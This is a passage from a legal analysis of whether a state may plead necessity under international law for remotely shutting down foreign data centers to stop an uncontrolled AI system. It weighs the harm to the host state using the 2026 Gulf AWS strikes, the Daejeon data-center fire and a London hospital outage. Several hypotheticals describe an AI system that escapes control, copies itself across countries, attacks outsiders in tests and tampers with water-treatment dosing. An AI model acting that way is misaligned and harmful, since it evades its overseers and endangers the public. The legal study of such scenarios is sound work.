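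The danger must also be grave, and A should be able to describe it in terms an engineer would recognize. For example, "The system has changed the chlorine dosing twice today, and our operators expect to lose control of the plant by tonight" describes a grave and imminent peril, provided that the operators' records support it. "An AI system has entered our network" describes only a security breach. A court could assess the claim about the plant without a theory of superintelligence, in much the same way as if the cause were a human hacker or a broken valve.

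The case is harder if an uncontrolled system is copying itself from country to country but has not yet attacked anything essential. Even if a court accepted the Tallinn experts' wider view of imminence, A would need evidence of what the system was likely to do next, which general findings could help provide. If AISI had tested the same model and seen it attack outsiders in a fifth of its runs, and the escaped copy had access to a power company's networks, A could rely on both facts together. H would answer that AISI's test was permissive and that its task sometimes had no permitted solution. The court would have to decide how closely the test resembled the real situation, and A would probably need more than one test to persuade it.

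A's plea would be weakest if A disabled a system still in training in H on the ground that it might be dangerous when finished. A could produce forecasts, surveys and the speeches to the Security Council, and a court might agree that the worry was reasonable, but A would still be asking it to excuse a breach because of harm that was "merely apprehended as possible". A developer's own tests could perhaps change this if they showed that the system had already evaded control and that its next version was about to go into service without any means of stopping it. Nothing disclosed in 2026 comes close to showing this.

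Outside review would make any of this evidence more credible, but it is slow. METR's findings appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. A could not wait that long while its water supply was under attack. A court that judged A on the evidence reasonably available at the time would require A only to have preserved enough evidence for someone else to check afterwards, not to have finished an investigation. A warning to H before the shutdown would help preserve that evidence. If A and H had an incident channel of the kind the United States and China are building, a message sent through it would record what A knew and when, and H could not later say that A had invented the peril to justify the shutdown.

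## Evidence of what a host state loses when data centers stop

H's losses would be easier to prove than A's danger, but H would still have to show how serious they were. No government has publicly said that it disabled foreign data centers to stop an AI system, so the useful comparisons are outages with other causes, mainly Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 and a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025. The strikes were acts of war, but they are relevant here only for what people lost when the servers stopped.

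Explosives and fire destroy machines, whereas A could cut the network links and reconnect the intact machines once the danger had passed. The Gulf and Korean cases therefore probably overstate how much data H would lose permanently. They are a better guide to the first days of an outage, when users know only that a service has stopped working.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into at least three separately powered sites called availability zones. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region and one zone in Bahrain went offline. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from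 the fire suppression systems did further damage.

A customer that ran its service in one zone and kept a standby copy in another was protected against an ordinary fire, but in the UAE it could lose both on the same day. State A would create the same problem if the AI system ran in two zones and it disconnected both.

The major UAE lenders Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, also listed the food-delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa. It reported that customers could not reach data they had stored with AWS before the strikes, although several services were coming back online from AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia.

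Accounts differ on how much disruption the strikes caused. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press story that Fortune published two days after the strikes, wrote that they appeared to have caused only "localized and limited disruption". Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) described "widespread disruption" to operations a week later. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, described effects on government systems, banking, payments, transport and logistics. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, made the broadest claim, of "regional and global disruptions".

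Much of the disagreement comes from the writers' different comparisons. The Associated Press story compared the strikes with earlier software failures at AWS that had interrupted services around the world, and by that standard the damage was local. Christian gives no figures for global effects, and the customers he names are all Gulf businesses. "Localized and limited" therefore fairly describes the geographic extent of the damage. But it does little to support A's case, because Article 25 protects the host state's own essential interests, and an outage confined to H could still be a disaster for H.

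The story also dates from 3 March, when AWS was reporting progress with its repairs and nobody yet knew how long they would take.

### What happened to the banks

ADCB's case is the best documented. Its mobile app and customer contact centre were down for 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate platforms kept working, according to *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (Khan, 2026). Customers could therefore still withdraw cash, and companies could still pay their staff. The bank said the disruption had not compromised customer data or accounts.

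ADCB did not say what had caused the failure. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told reporters that the outage had affected financial institutions that use AWS (The Express Tribune, 2026). This makes a link between the outage and a bank's failure plausible but does not prove it for any one bank. H would need stronger evidence, and could ask its banks for records of which systems ran in the disabled building and when each one stopped.

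*UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that on 5 March the governor of the UAE Central Bank, Khaled Balama, said banks were operating normally, "without disruption nationwide". He cited a capital adequacy ratio of 17 per cent and a liquidity coverage ratio above 146 per cent. These figures show that the banks could absorb losses and meet withdrawals, but they do not measure how many customers failed to make a payment that week. A central bank governor also has good reason to sound calm during a war, since a run on the banks would do more damage than an app outage.

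The regulator's actions suggest that it was more worried than its statement implied. Semafor reported that by 10 March the regulator had temporarily allowed banks to move some data to data centers abroad, despite the UAE's usual strict rules on keeping customer data in the country. Regulators elsewhere in the Gulf had not relaxed their rules. A court would probably learn more from an emergency exemption than from a reassuring statement. But the exemption may have been a precaution against further strikes, so it does not prove that payments had already failed on a large scale.

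There is less evidence about public bodies. AWS said the damage had impaired services that government entities relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*. Neither AWS's statement nor Buzatu's article names a ministry or hospital that stopped working. A state could not prove serious harm to its government or patients with evidence this general.

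### Recovery of the buildings and recovery of the users

In the first days AWS estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. At the end of April it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September AWS gave up on restoring part of the infrastructure. It could not recover data held only in one of the three UAE zones, or any data held only in Bahrain. It had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, and the whole region had gone offline. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

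The buildings were out of action for six months, but many users waited much less. AWS said that most customers in both regions had re-established their operations elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. The company has a commercial interest in saying so and did not say how many had failed to do so, but the services that returned from other regions within days are consistent with its claim. H should measure its losses by the days its patients or bank customers went without a service, which may be far fewer than the days the building was out of action.

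Bahrain also shows the value of a warning. After the strike damaged the first zone there in March, AWS told customers to move, and most had done so before the second zone failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The software company Kong at first kept its Bahrain service available on fewer zones. On 23 March it reported more errors across the service, and on 2 April it had no date for restoring it and was urging customers to move to the European Union, Australia, India or the United States (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). Customers in the UAE had no such time to move, because two zones failed together. Even a day's notice from A would put H's hospitals closer to the position of the customers in Bahrain.

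Some customers could not move their data, however much warning they had. Christian points out that government agencies, banks and health care providers in the region often must legally keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the local sites to recover. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, adds that a customer may permanently lose a backup kept in the same region to satisfy such a law, and that moving data abroad in an emergency may be illegal.

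H can argue that these laws made the harm worse, because its public services could not move abroad. A can answer that H wrote the laws and could have suspended them, as the UAE Central Bank did for its banks within ten days. But A should expect this problem, since a country that requires its hospitals to store records at home is more likely to have hospital records in the data center that A wants to close.

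### The fire at South Korea's government data center

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon houses computer systems for many parts of the South Korean government. A lithium-ion battery caught fire there on the evening of 26 September 2025, while workers were replacing batteries in a server room. Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out. The Korea Times (2025) reported that 647 systems went offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal government networks.

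The fire directly damaged only 96 of them. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Those 551 shutdowns are the closest match in these cases to A's, because staff deliberately switched off working government services to contain a danger.

Restoring the systems took three months. Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) reported that the government had restored 46 services by the Monday after the fire, including its main public portal, Government24, and the post office's financial systems. Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%* reported that by 13 October the official count of affected systems had risen to 709, and 284 of them (40 per cent) were running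 again. The rate for the most important grade of systems was 77.5 per cent, which suggests that staff restored those first. The last systems returned at the end of December, and the government declared the recovery complete 95 days after the fire.

On 13 October, two and a half weeks after the fire, 425 systems were still down, more than four times as many as it had directly damaged according to the first count. Several hundred of the 425 had probably not burned, though the fire may have damaged some of the 62 systems added later, and some intact systems may have depended on ruined equipment. A therefore could not assume that H's services would return within minutes of A lifting the block. Staff in H might have to check the systems and restart them in the right order, and they would need power and cooling to do it.

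The disruptions ranged from annoying to serious. People had trouble with postal deliveries just before Chuseok, the autumn holiday, and with the mobile identity cards that some used for internet banking. Families struggled to book cremations online. Companies lost access to the state procurement system, and officials without email turned to private messaging apps, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The safety ministry also named the police, fire and customs agencies among those affected, but this does not mean that emergency calls went unanswered.

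The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, which stored officials' working files online. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that 858 terabytes were lost and that the system had 125,000 users. G-Drive had no backup, allegedly because it was too large to copy.

Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* states that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups, while Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites data from a lawmaker's office showing that none of them had disaster recovery. Both can be true because a backup is a copy of the data, whereas disaster recovery means a second system that is ready to take over. With only a backup, staff must find or build machines before they can load the copy. H's hospital could therefore truthfully tell a court that it had backups even if it had spent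 weeks offline.

The National Assembly afterwards approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the center, and another 49 billion won for emergency equipment and a switch to private cloud services. This spending is some evidence of how highly the government valued the systems after losing them, although the ageing site would have needed some of the money anyway.

### Patients

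The Daejeon fire also stopped the system through which South Korean doctors and laboratories report infectious diseases to the national disease control agency. The system was down for 32 days, until 28 October. The agency moved reports of the most dangerous diseases to a telephone hotline. There were too many reports of more common diseases to handle by phone and fax, so within a day the agency built online forms for local health centers to fill in. Clinics that monitored illnesses such as influenza sent in spreadsheets.

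When the system returned, the agency compared its records with the forms for the main groups of more common diseases. Health centers had reported 3,913 cases through the forms, and the restored system held 4,098, so the improvised reporting had captured about 95 per cent of the cases. Laboratories had probably confirmed some of the rest only later. The agency had no measure of whether slower reporting had harmed anyone.

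Surgeons often cannot wait a few hours for matching blood, although a disease report can usually be delayed that long. In June 2024 criminals encrypted the systems of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. The hospitals stayed open, sent some tests to other laboratories and relied more on type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients without waiting for a full match.

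A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors. Since a London hospital took a year to confirm one such death, the absence of reported deaths in the Gulf may mean only that nobody has looked closely. A contributing factor also does not prove that the outage killed the patient, so H might be able to show that a shutdown endangered patients without being able to prove that it killed anyone.

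### Who else is in the building

There is good evidence that AI workloads and public services can share infrastructure, but none that would support a percentage for how much they overlap. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that US military computing networks run on the same commercial clouds as banks and ride-hailing apps. Several news organizations reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, during its strikes on Iran. Iran's Fars news agency said that the Bahrain facility was deliberately targeted because of such uses. AWS declined to comment, and it is not known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

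Even after the most closely studied attack on a data center, outsiders cannot tell whether an important AI system was running inside. Buzatu explains that this is normal because providers move work between sites as demand changes and, for commercial and security reasons, do not let outsiders see which data or programs a site is processing at a given moment.

A fire in New Delhi on 5 June 2026 shows the same difficulty with ordinary tenants. It broke out in a data center that Tata Communications leases, and Google was among the customers affected, according to w.media's *Tata Communications recovers majority of data following Next-Gen Tower fire* (2026). Tata recovered most of the data, but Kalra and Vengattil reported for Reuters that one customer, Matrix, said it had lost customer data. Weeks after the fire, Reuters could not identify other affected companies. A's intelligence agencies may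 do better than journalists, but they would have hours instead of weeks. Asking the cloud provider would be quicker, if it answered.

The risk that a data center has tenants unknown to State A probably depends on the type of site. A campus built mainly for AI, such as the 5-gigawatt Stargate project planned in Abu Dhabi, may hold few hospital records, while an ordinary cloud region rents capacity to anyone. State A would have to assume that an ordinary region serves other customers unless it had evidence to the contrary.

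Users in other countries can also lose services. In October 2025 a "global cloud infrastructure disruption" affected a few Bahraini government systems, websites and apps, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority (*Digital Government Services are now operating normally after resolving the technical issue*, 2025). The authority did not name the provider and said everything was working again by 23 October. T, the third country with tax records in H's cloud region, faces the same kind of loss on a larger scale and for longer. Abuwasel writes that many companies with no real presence in the Middle East discovered in March 2026 that their computing ran through the region. He gives no number, so his claim shows that such exposure exists but not how common it is.

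Laws keep many governments' records out of foreign data centers, which should limit losses like T's. But AWS has only 39 regions, so most countries have none, and a government that wants to use AWS must often send its work abroad. The March strikes may have made this dependence on foreign data centers more common. Customers in the Gulf recovered by moving to Europe, the United States and Asia, and a shutdown in one of those places would now affect those who moved there.

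### Telling an inconvenience from a serious impairment

| Outage | Duration | Share of service lost | Substitutes | Lost for good | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE, from March 2026 | More than six months for the buildings, days for some customers | Two of three zones at first | AWS regions abroad, where the law allowed | Data held only in one zone | None reported |
| AWS in Bahrain, from March 2026 | Not restored by mid-September | One zone in March, the whole region in April | AWS regions abroad, where the law allowed | Data held only in Bahrain | None reported |
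| ADCB, March 2026 | 48 hours | Mobile app and contact centre | Branches, cash machines and web banking | None, according to the bank | None reported |
| Government systems in Daejeon, September 2025 | 40 per cent restored after 18 days, all after 95 | 709 systems | Private messaging apps for officials | 858 terabytes of working files | None reported |
| Disease reporting in South Korea, September 2025 | 32 days | The national electronic system | Hotline, online forms and spreadsheets | None reported | Effect on patients not measured |
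| Blood tests in London, June 2024 | Months | Much of the testing for two hospital trusts | Other laboratories and type O blood | None reported | One, with a delayed result among the causes |

The length of an outage alone is a poor guide to its harm. South Korea's disease reporting was down for a month, yet the agency still received most of its information on time. The harm depended on how soon people needed the service and whether they had another way to get it. ADCB's customers had three other ways to reach their money. A patient waiting for a blood result may have only one way to get it, and no time to look for another. The ADCB outage looks like the "mere inconvenience" that the Dutch government would not accept as a ground for necessity, but the London outage does not.

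Substitutes also have limits. The Korean agency could take a few urgent reports by telephone but needed new software for thousands of routine ones. Doctors can write notes by hand for a day or two, but each further day adds paper that somebody must read and later copy into the system. An outage can therefore go from inconvenient to serious without any further failure, so H should note when its hospitals began to cancel treatment as well as when the records disappeared.

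The share of a national service that fails matters because it determines whether people can go elsewhere. If one bank's app stops working, its customers may have an account at another bank. In March at least four UAE lenders had trouble in the same week, which made a second account less useful. Government services often have no alternative. South Koreans had no substitute for Government24, and H's people could not register a birth with another country's ministry. A small site that runs the only copy of a national register could therefore matter more to H than a large one that hosts company websites.

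Permanent data loss is the hardest harm to repair. Officials can rewrite some of the documents that disappeared with G-Drive, but nobody can recreate a patient's old scans. A remote shutdown need not destroy data, so a court would want to know why A's did. If A damaged the disks by cutting power to the building when disconnecting the network would have been enough, the lost records would be evidence of the harm to H and also against A's choice of method.

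By these measures, the first weeks after the Daejeon fire are a difficult case. Nobody is known to have died, and the police and fire services kept operating, but hundreds of public systems were down at once and most had no alternative. The second week was much easier for ordinary people than the first weekend because the portal and postal finance systems were back. If H suffered something similar, it could reasonably claim serious harm, and the strength of that claim would depend on which systems returned first.

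The best evidence in the London case came from the hospital, which traced how a delayed result had affected one patient. H's hospitals should likewise keep a log, from the first hour, of the treatments they postponed, the patients they sent elsewhere and the results that arrived late. Such records could show whether the shutdown affected patients, which a count of disabled servers cannot show.

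## Three cases weighed under two readings of the test

A court that has A's network records and H's hospital logs still needs a rule for comparing them. Lawyers disagree about what that rule is, and the rule the court chooses can decide which state wins.

### The dispute over paragraph 1(b)

Paragraph 1(b) of Article 25 bars serious impairment of an essential interest, no matter what the shutdown saved. In paragraph 17 of its commentary, the International Law Commission repeats that condition, then restates it, with the phrase "In other words", as a requirement that state A's interest outweigh all others.

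The two sentences mean different things, although the Commission evidently thought they meant the same. Suppose A saves a city's water supply and in doing so puts a group of H's hospitals out of action for a week. A's interest may well outweigh H's, which satisfies paragraph 17 of the commentary, which the balancing reading follows. But A has still seriously impaired an essential interest. The article forbids this, and so does the bar reading, which follows it.

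Manton traces the mismatch to 1980. Ago's original wording plainly called for a comparison, but the Commission's Drafting Committee replaced it with something close to the present text, for "greater clarity and precision". Its chairman, Stephan Verosta, insisted that the new words still implied a comparison. This is good evidence that the drafters wanted courts to weigh the interests, but weaker evidence of what states have accepted, since a government that relies on the article has no particular reason to look up a committee chairman's remarks. The balancing reading is therefore more likely to be what the Commission meant, while the bar reading is closer to what the Dutch, French and Czech governments have since written about cyber operations.

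Older writers do not settle the matter either. Manton counts Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, who wrote on the law of nations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as supporters of weighing. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity in the Law of State Responsibility*, finds no weighing in the early writers. He reads them as letting a state whose existence was in danger take any measure it needed, however much it injured others. Yet Sloane quotes a passage in which Vattel lets a starving nation force only those neighbours "who have more than they want for themselves" to sell it food. A neighbour that was also short of food could presumably refuse. By the same logic, H could refuse to give up servers that its hospitals needed, however many people were in danger in A. Vattel's limit therefore looks more like a fixed bar on taking what a neighbour needs than a weighing of the two states'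 interests.

Sloane objects to borrowing the balance from national criminal law, which already ranks the interests. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin because almost every legal system ranks life above property. Legislatures and courts set that ranking, not the hiker, and a judge can check afterwards whether the hiker applied it correctly.

Sloane gives five reasons why this does not transfer easily to states. States do not share a ranking of interests as citizens of one country broadly do. Their peoples also disagree about basic moral and cultural values. There is no world legislature whose choices a court could extend to an unforeseen emergency. The law of state responsibility, unlike national law, applies one set of rules to breaches of every kind of obligation. Finally, a state must judge its own necessity when it acts, and often no court has the power to review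 that judgment later. The Belgian lawyer Charles de Visscher made a similar objection in 1916, soon after Germany invaded his country on a plea of necessity.

Manton's reply relies on the law of countermeasures. In an arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the arbitrators admitted that they could judge the proportionality of countermeasures only by approximation, and they asked whether the measures were *clearly* disproportionate. Manton would treat close cases of necessity similarly, requiring the acting state to show that the weight and urgency of its interest clearly outweigh those of the other state's interest. He cites in support the scholar Bin Cheng, who thought that only a "great disparity" between two interests could justify setting aside a legal right.

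Manton's reply works better when there are patients on both sides, because A and H already agree that lives matter and disagree only about how many people are in danger and how soon. Comparing clean water in A with a population register in H is harder, and Sloane's objection still has force there, because the two governments may never have agreed on how much a register is worth.

### Three shutdowns

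A faces the same danger in all three invented cases below. An uncontrolled AI system running on servers in H is changing the chlorine dosing at waterworks that supply two million people in A, and the operators expect to lose control of the plant by evening. A disconnects the site by remote command. A can prove all of this, no milder measure would have worked, and A did not contribute to the emergency, so only paragraph 1(b) remains to be applied.

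| Site in H | What H loses | Bar reading | Balancing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campus that runs only AI | One developer's computing | Plea succeeds | Plea succeeds |
| A commercial cloud region | Records at four of twelve hospitals and two banks' apps, for 48 hours | Depends on whether the harm to the hospitals is serious | Plea probably succeeds |
| A small state's only government data center | Registers, benefits and medical records, for three weeks | Plea fails | Depends on whether the court compares people or states |

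**The AI campus.** H could argue that its territorial sovereignty is an essential interest. But if a court treated any breach of sovereignty as a serious impairment, no state could plead necessity for an act on another's territory, and the court would have no reason to consider the act's effects. The better view is that respect for sovereignty is the obligation A broke, and that H must show some further harm. Lost tax revenue from the campus would be a weak candidate because tribunals have been sceptical about revenue.

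H has a stronger argument if it points to who uses the campus. Even a site that runs only AI may matter to patients if doctors in H use the developer's model to read scans. If radiologists can read the scans themselves, only more slowly, the harm is small. If the hospitals have let most of their radiologists go, the campus should be treated like the cloud region in the second case. H might also use the site for its own defence, but to rely on that, it would have to show a court something about systems it would rather keep secret.

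A rival state would gain most from closing a site of this kind, because the campus holds H's AI industry and little else. Paragraph 1(b) hardly protects H there, so H has to rely on paragraph 1(a), which requires A to prove the peril.

**The cloud region.** Eight of the twelve hospitals switch to a copy of their records in another region within three hours. The other four work on paper for two days, send some ambulances elsewhere and postpone 300 operations. The disruption at these four hospitals could decide the case. Two banks also lose their apps, but this will not decide the case because their customers can still use cash machines and branches, much as ADCB's customers could in the UAE.

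On the bar reading, the court decides whether the harm to the hospitals was serious without considering the waterworks. A would emphasize that two thirds of the hospitals were barely affected and that surgeons carried out the postponed operations the following week. H would point to London, where an outage delayed a blood result and a patient died. If the court sides with H, the plea fails, even though A protected the water of two million people.

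Judges might find that hard to accept, and might avoid it by deciding that two days on paper were not a serious impairment. Arimatsu and Schmitt defend the bar reading but come close to allowing this, since they would consider the competing interests when deciding how serious an impairment is. The two readings may therefore produce the same result in cases of moderate harm, although a court using the bar reading would be less open about its reasons.

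On the balancing reading, A has a strong case. Both sides are protecting people's health, but the danger in A affects far more people and will arrive within hours. The answer would change if the AI system had reached only the waterworks' billing computers. A would then have cut off access to four hospitals' records to protect billing data, and it would also have failed to show a grave peril.

**The small state.** H has 600,000 people and one government data center. To help pay for the building, the government rents its spare racks to a foreign AI developer, whose system uses the same storage and log-in systems as everything else at the site. Disconnecting the AI system takes the whole site offline, and H's small technical staff need three weeks to restore services. Pensions and benefits arrive late, border posts switch to paper lists, and every public hospital loses access to its records.

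This is a serious impairment in the ordinary sense of the words, so A's plea fails on the bar reading. It would fail even if the system were about to poison the water of 40 million people. A could lawfully stop the system on the AI campus but not in H's government building, and the only difference is who else was using the site. Supporters of the bar reading can defend this result because the people of H did nothing to cause the danger. But it creates a bad incentive, since a developer could block a necessity plea by offering a health ministry cheap space in the same racks.

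The balancing reading gives no clear answer, because lawyers do not agree on what to weigh. If tribunals followed Sloane and compared human welfare, the poisoning of up to two million people would outweigh three weeks without services for 600,000. Cheng inferred from the equality of states that their conflicting interests are equally important. A court following him would consider that A stood to lose one region's water supply, while H lost most of its government. If the court counted people instead, small states would nearly always lose to large ones, and their legal equality would mean little in an emergency.

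A's better argument rests on the kind of harm, not the number of people affected. Deaths from poisoning are irreversible, whereas H can pay a pension late. H would answer that its hospitals lost their records too, and that a late pension is not a minor matter to someone with no savings. I expect reasonable judges would differ on whether A's interest clearly outweighs H's, as Manton requires. A could improve its position by sending H replacement servers and engineers on the first day, because one week of disruption would be much easier to outweigh than three.

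If A's plea succeeds, any compensation covers only material loss, which the International Law Commission describes as narrower than damage elsewhere in the articles. If the plea fails, A owes H full reparation, and H may take countermeasures to obtain it. For the small state, the choice of reading therefore determines what A owes and whether H may take countermeasures.

### A 5 per cent chance of ten million deaths

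Now suppose that A fears something much worse than poisoned water. Its scientists put the chance that the AI system will kill ten million people at 5 per cent. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000

The figure of 500,000 deaths is an average over many such cases. In nineteen cases out of twenty nobody dies, and in the twentieth ten million people do. If the three-week shutdown in the small state would contribute to 20 deaths among hospital patients, A's figure is 25,000 times H's, and A prevails in any comparison of the two. Those deaths might also turn the shutdown into a use of force, which would defeat the plea on its own, but that question is set aside here.

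If the arithmetic decided the case, A would win whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded 20 divided by 10,000,000, or one in 500,000. Nobody can reliably tell a danger that small from no danger when the event has never happened. A state could therefore win almost any comparison by naming a large enough disaster.

Paragraph 1(a) prevents this by requiring A to establish the peril before a court compares anything. A does not have to prove that ten million people will die, because the ICJ accepted in the Danube case that a peril is by nature a risk. But a distant peril must still be certain and inevitable. Manton concludes that the test really requires likelihood, and that how soon the danger would occur matters mainly because a near danger is easier to prove and leaves fewer alternatives. A 5 per cent chance is far from certain, and most people would not call it likely.

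No court has set a minimum probability, however, and a 5 per cent danger may sometimes be enough. Suppose the AI system has raised the pressure in a gas network to a level at which one valve in twenty burst in the manufacturer's tests. That 5 per cent is a measurement of an existing danger, and A could prove it with engineering records. When researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, they are usually expressing how worried they are, because they have no earlier catastrophes to count. A peril estimated that way is close to what the Commission meant by one "merely apprehended as possible".

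A might try to combine the two by proving the smaller danger to its waterworks, which satisfies paragraph 1(a), and then asking the court to add the 500,000 expected deaths when it weighs the interests. H has a good answer in paragraph 17, which compares "the interest relied on" with all other considerations. A can rely only on an interest that it has shown to be in grave and imminent peril. Otherwise any state with a proven but modest grievance could win the comparison by adding an unproven catastrophe.

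The figure of 500,000 is also correct only if the shutdown removes the whole danger. If copies of the system on other servers leave a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, A has reduced the risk by one percentage point, which prevents an expected 100,000 deaths. If the copies can do everything the original could, the shutdown prevents no deaths but still disrupts H's government.

The calculation is still useful to A's government because it shows that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on inspections, warnings to H and an agreed procedure for stopping AI workloads. A government might also act on the figure, accept that it had broken the law and offer H full reparation. That could be defensible, but it is not the same as a successful plea of necessity.

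### When the host state faces the same catastrophe

If the AI system threatens everyone, A can argue that the shutdown did not impair H's net interest, because H lost its records for three weeks but kept its population alive. Ago made a similar point about the fur seals in 1980, telling the Commission that without the Russian ban, an ecological disaster would have harmed other states as well as Russia.

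The seals were an easier case, because the losses and the gains fell on largely the same people. British hunters gave up part of a season's catch and would still have seals to hunt later. In H, a patient who misses treatment gains nothing from other people's survival. The wording of paragraph 1(b) also counts against A. It protects "an essential interest", so a benefit to one of H's interests does not cancel serious harm to another. On the bar reading, the argument fails in this form.

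A has a stronger argument if it can show that the same hospitals would have been worse off had it not acted. Suppose the AI system was going to erase their records on Friday, and A disconnected the servers on Thursday. The hospitals then lost access for three weeks to records that they would otherwise have lost for good. Even on the bar reading, a court could find that A had not impaired H's interest at all, because H's hospitals had better access to their records than they would have had otherwise. But A would need evidence that the system was going to erase the records as strong as its evidence about its own waterworks.

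On the balancing reading, a shared danger counts more directly, because A's action also protects people in H. If 100,000 of the ten million people in danger live in H, a 5 per cent chance means 5,000 expected deaths there, compared with the 20 that the shutdown would contribute to. As before, the weakness of this figure is that A has not established the peril, either for H's people or for its own.

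H's government may also have considered the danger and decided to keep the servers running. Ago described an essential interest as one of exceptional importance to the state that asserts it, and Manton doubts that one state, or even a tribunal, is well placed to tell another state what matters to it. A benefits from that deference when it describes its own interests, so it can hardly deny H the same. If A could override H's decision for H's own good, H's consent would no longer matter, yet the Commission's articles make consent a separate ground. The argument is much more attractive when H has made no decision, for instance because the AI system has cut its government's communications. A would then not be contradicting H, though it still could not presume H's consent.

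### Community interests on both sides

Both states may invoke the interests of the international community, A because it prevented mass death and H because other countries depended on its servers. Schaller gives the example of a state that responds to a cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a larger region depends on for communication.

Under the bar reading, the plea would fail if A seriously impaired a community interest to save a far more important one, even though the community as a whole was better off. This result is strange, and a court might reasonably refuse to apply the bar here, even if it applied it to harm between two states. The usual reason for the bar is that an innocent party should not be harmed for someone else's safety, and here the same community is both harmed and protected. But that reason would still apply if the countries that lost their communications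 were not among those in danger from the AI system.

Weighing is harder when a community interest conflicts with one state's interest, as it would if A relied on the community's interest and H on the needs of its hospitals. Manton notes that a single state's interests are hard to compare with such diffuse ones. He also reports that Crawford later called the right to protect a community interest a "progressive development", meaning that the Commission was extending the law rather than recording it. One writer has suggested that states could rely on necessity to deliver aid to Syrian civilians without the Syrian government's consent, but no state appears to have done so.

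H might add that everyone has an interest in governments not switching off each other's data centers. Schaller warns that excessive use of the plea in cyberspace could destabilize international peace and security. But if this general interest were enough to defeat the plea, courts would have to reject every plea of necessity, since each one weakens respect for the rules a little. The interest should count when a particular shutdown creates a specific risk. For example, if H had nuclear weapons and its military command used the same cloud region, A's shutdown might lead officials to mistake a sudden loss of contact for the start of a war, which would endanger everyone.

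### A state's estimate of its own danger

Sloane thinks it unrealistic to expect officials to weigh another country's interests fairly against their own country's. Officials owe loyalty to their own people, and he suggests that putting foreigners first might betray that loyalty. A's ministers would hear about the waterworks from frightened operators and mayors, and about H's hospitals, if at all, from a short intelligence note. H will exaggerate too; Sloane expects the injured state to call its impairment "serious" in almost every case.

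Under the bar reading, a court looks only at the harm to H, which leaves records, so it does not have to rely on A's estimate of what it saved. Under the balancing reading, A gains by making the danger sound as large as possible, and H cannot easily contradict an account of something that never happened. This is probably the best argument for the bar reading, and it is stronger for AI than for most other dangers because there is little past experience to check A's claims against.

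Courts can correct for A's fears without adopting a bar. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude to decide whether an emergency threatens the life of the nation, and Manton reports that it had never rejected such a claim. But the court strictly examines whether the government's measures were needed. Manton would similarly defer to a state about which interests are essential to it, and allow no such latitude on the other conditions.

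A court can also check A's claims against its behaviour. When the Ottoman government pleaded that it could not pay six million francs to Russian claimants, the tribunal noted that the government had been borrowing at favourable rates and had paid off much of a debt of about 350 million francs. In the von Pezold case, Zimbabwe said that it had to tolerate the invasion of farms, but it had not declared a state of emergency under its own law. The tribunal treated this as relevant but not decisive evidence, and found that the threat was to the political survival of the government and its president.

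H's lawyers could ask similar questions about A. Did it tell its own people to stop drinking the water? Did it shut down copies of the same AI system in its own data centers, or only those in H? If A left the system running at home because its own hospitals shared the site, that would show how much it valued such hospitals, and the symmetry between the two states' interests would count heavily against A.

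### Oil spills, asteroids and solar geoengineering

Governments have already agreed how to weigh interests in one kind of emergency. The 1969 convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* bombing lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas to prevent oil pollution. Schaller explains that it requires the state to assess whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, and to consult and notify the other affected parties. It also has rules on compensation and settling disputes. Under Article V, the state must consider the extent and probability of the pollution, the likelihood that its measures will work and the damage they may cause.

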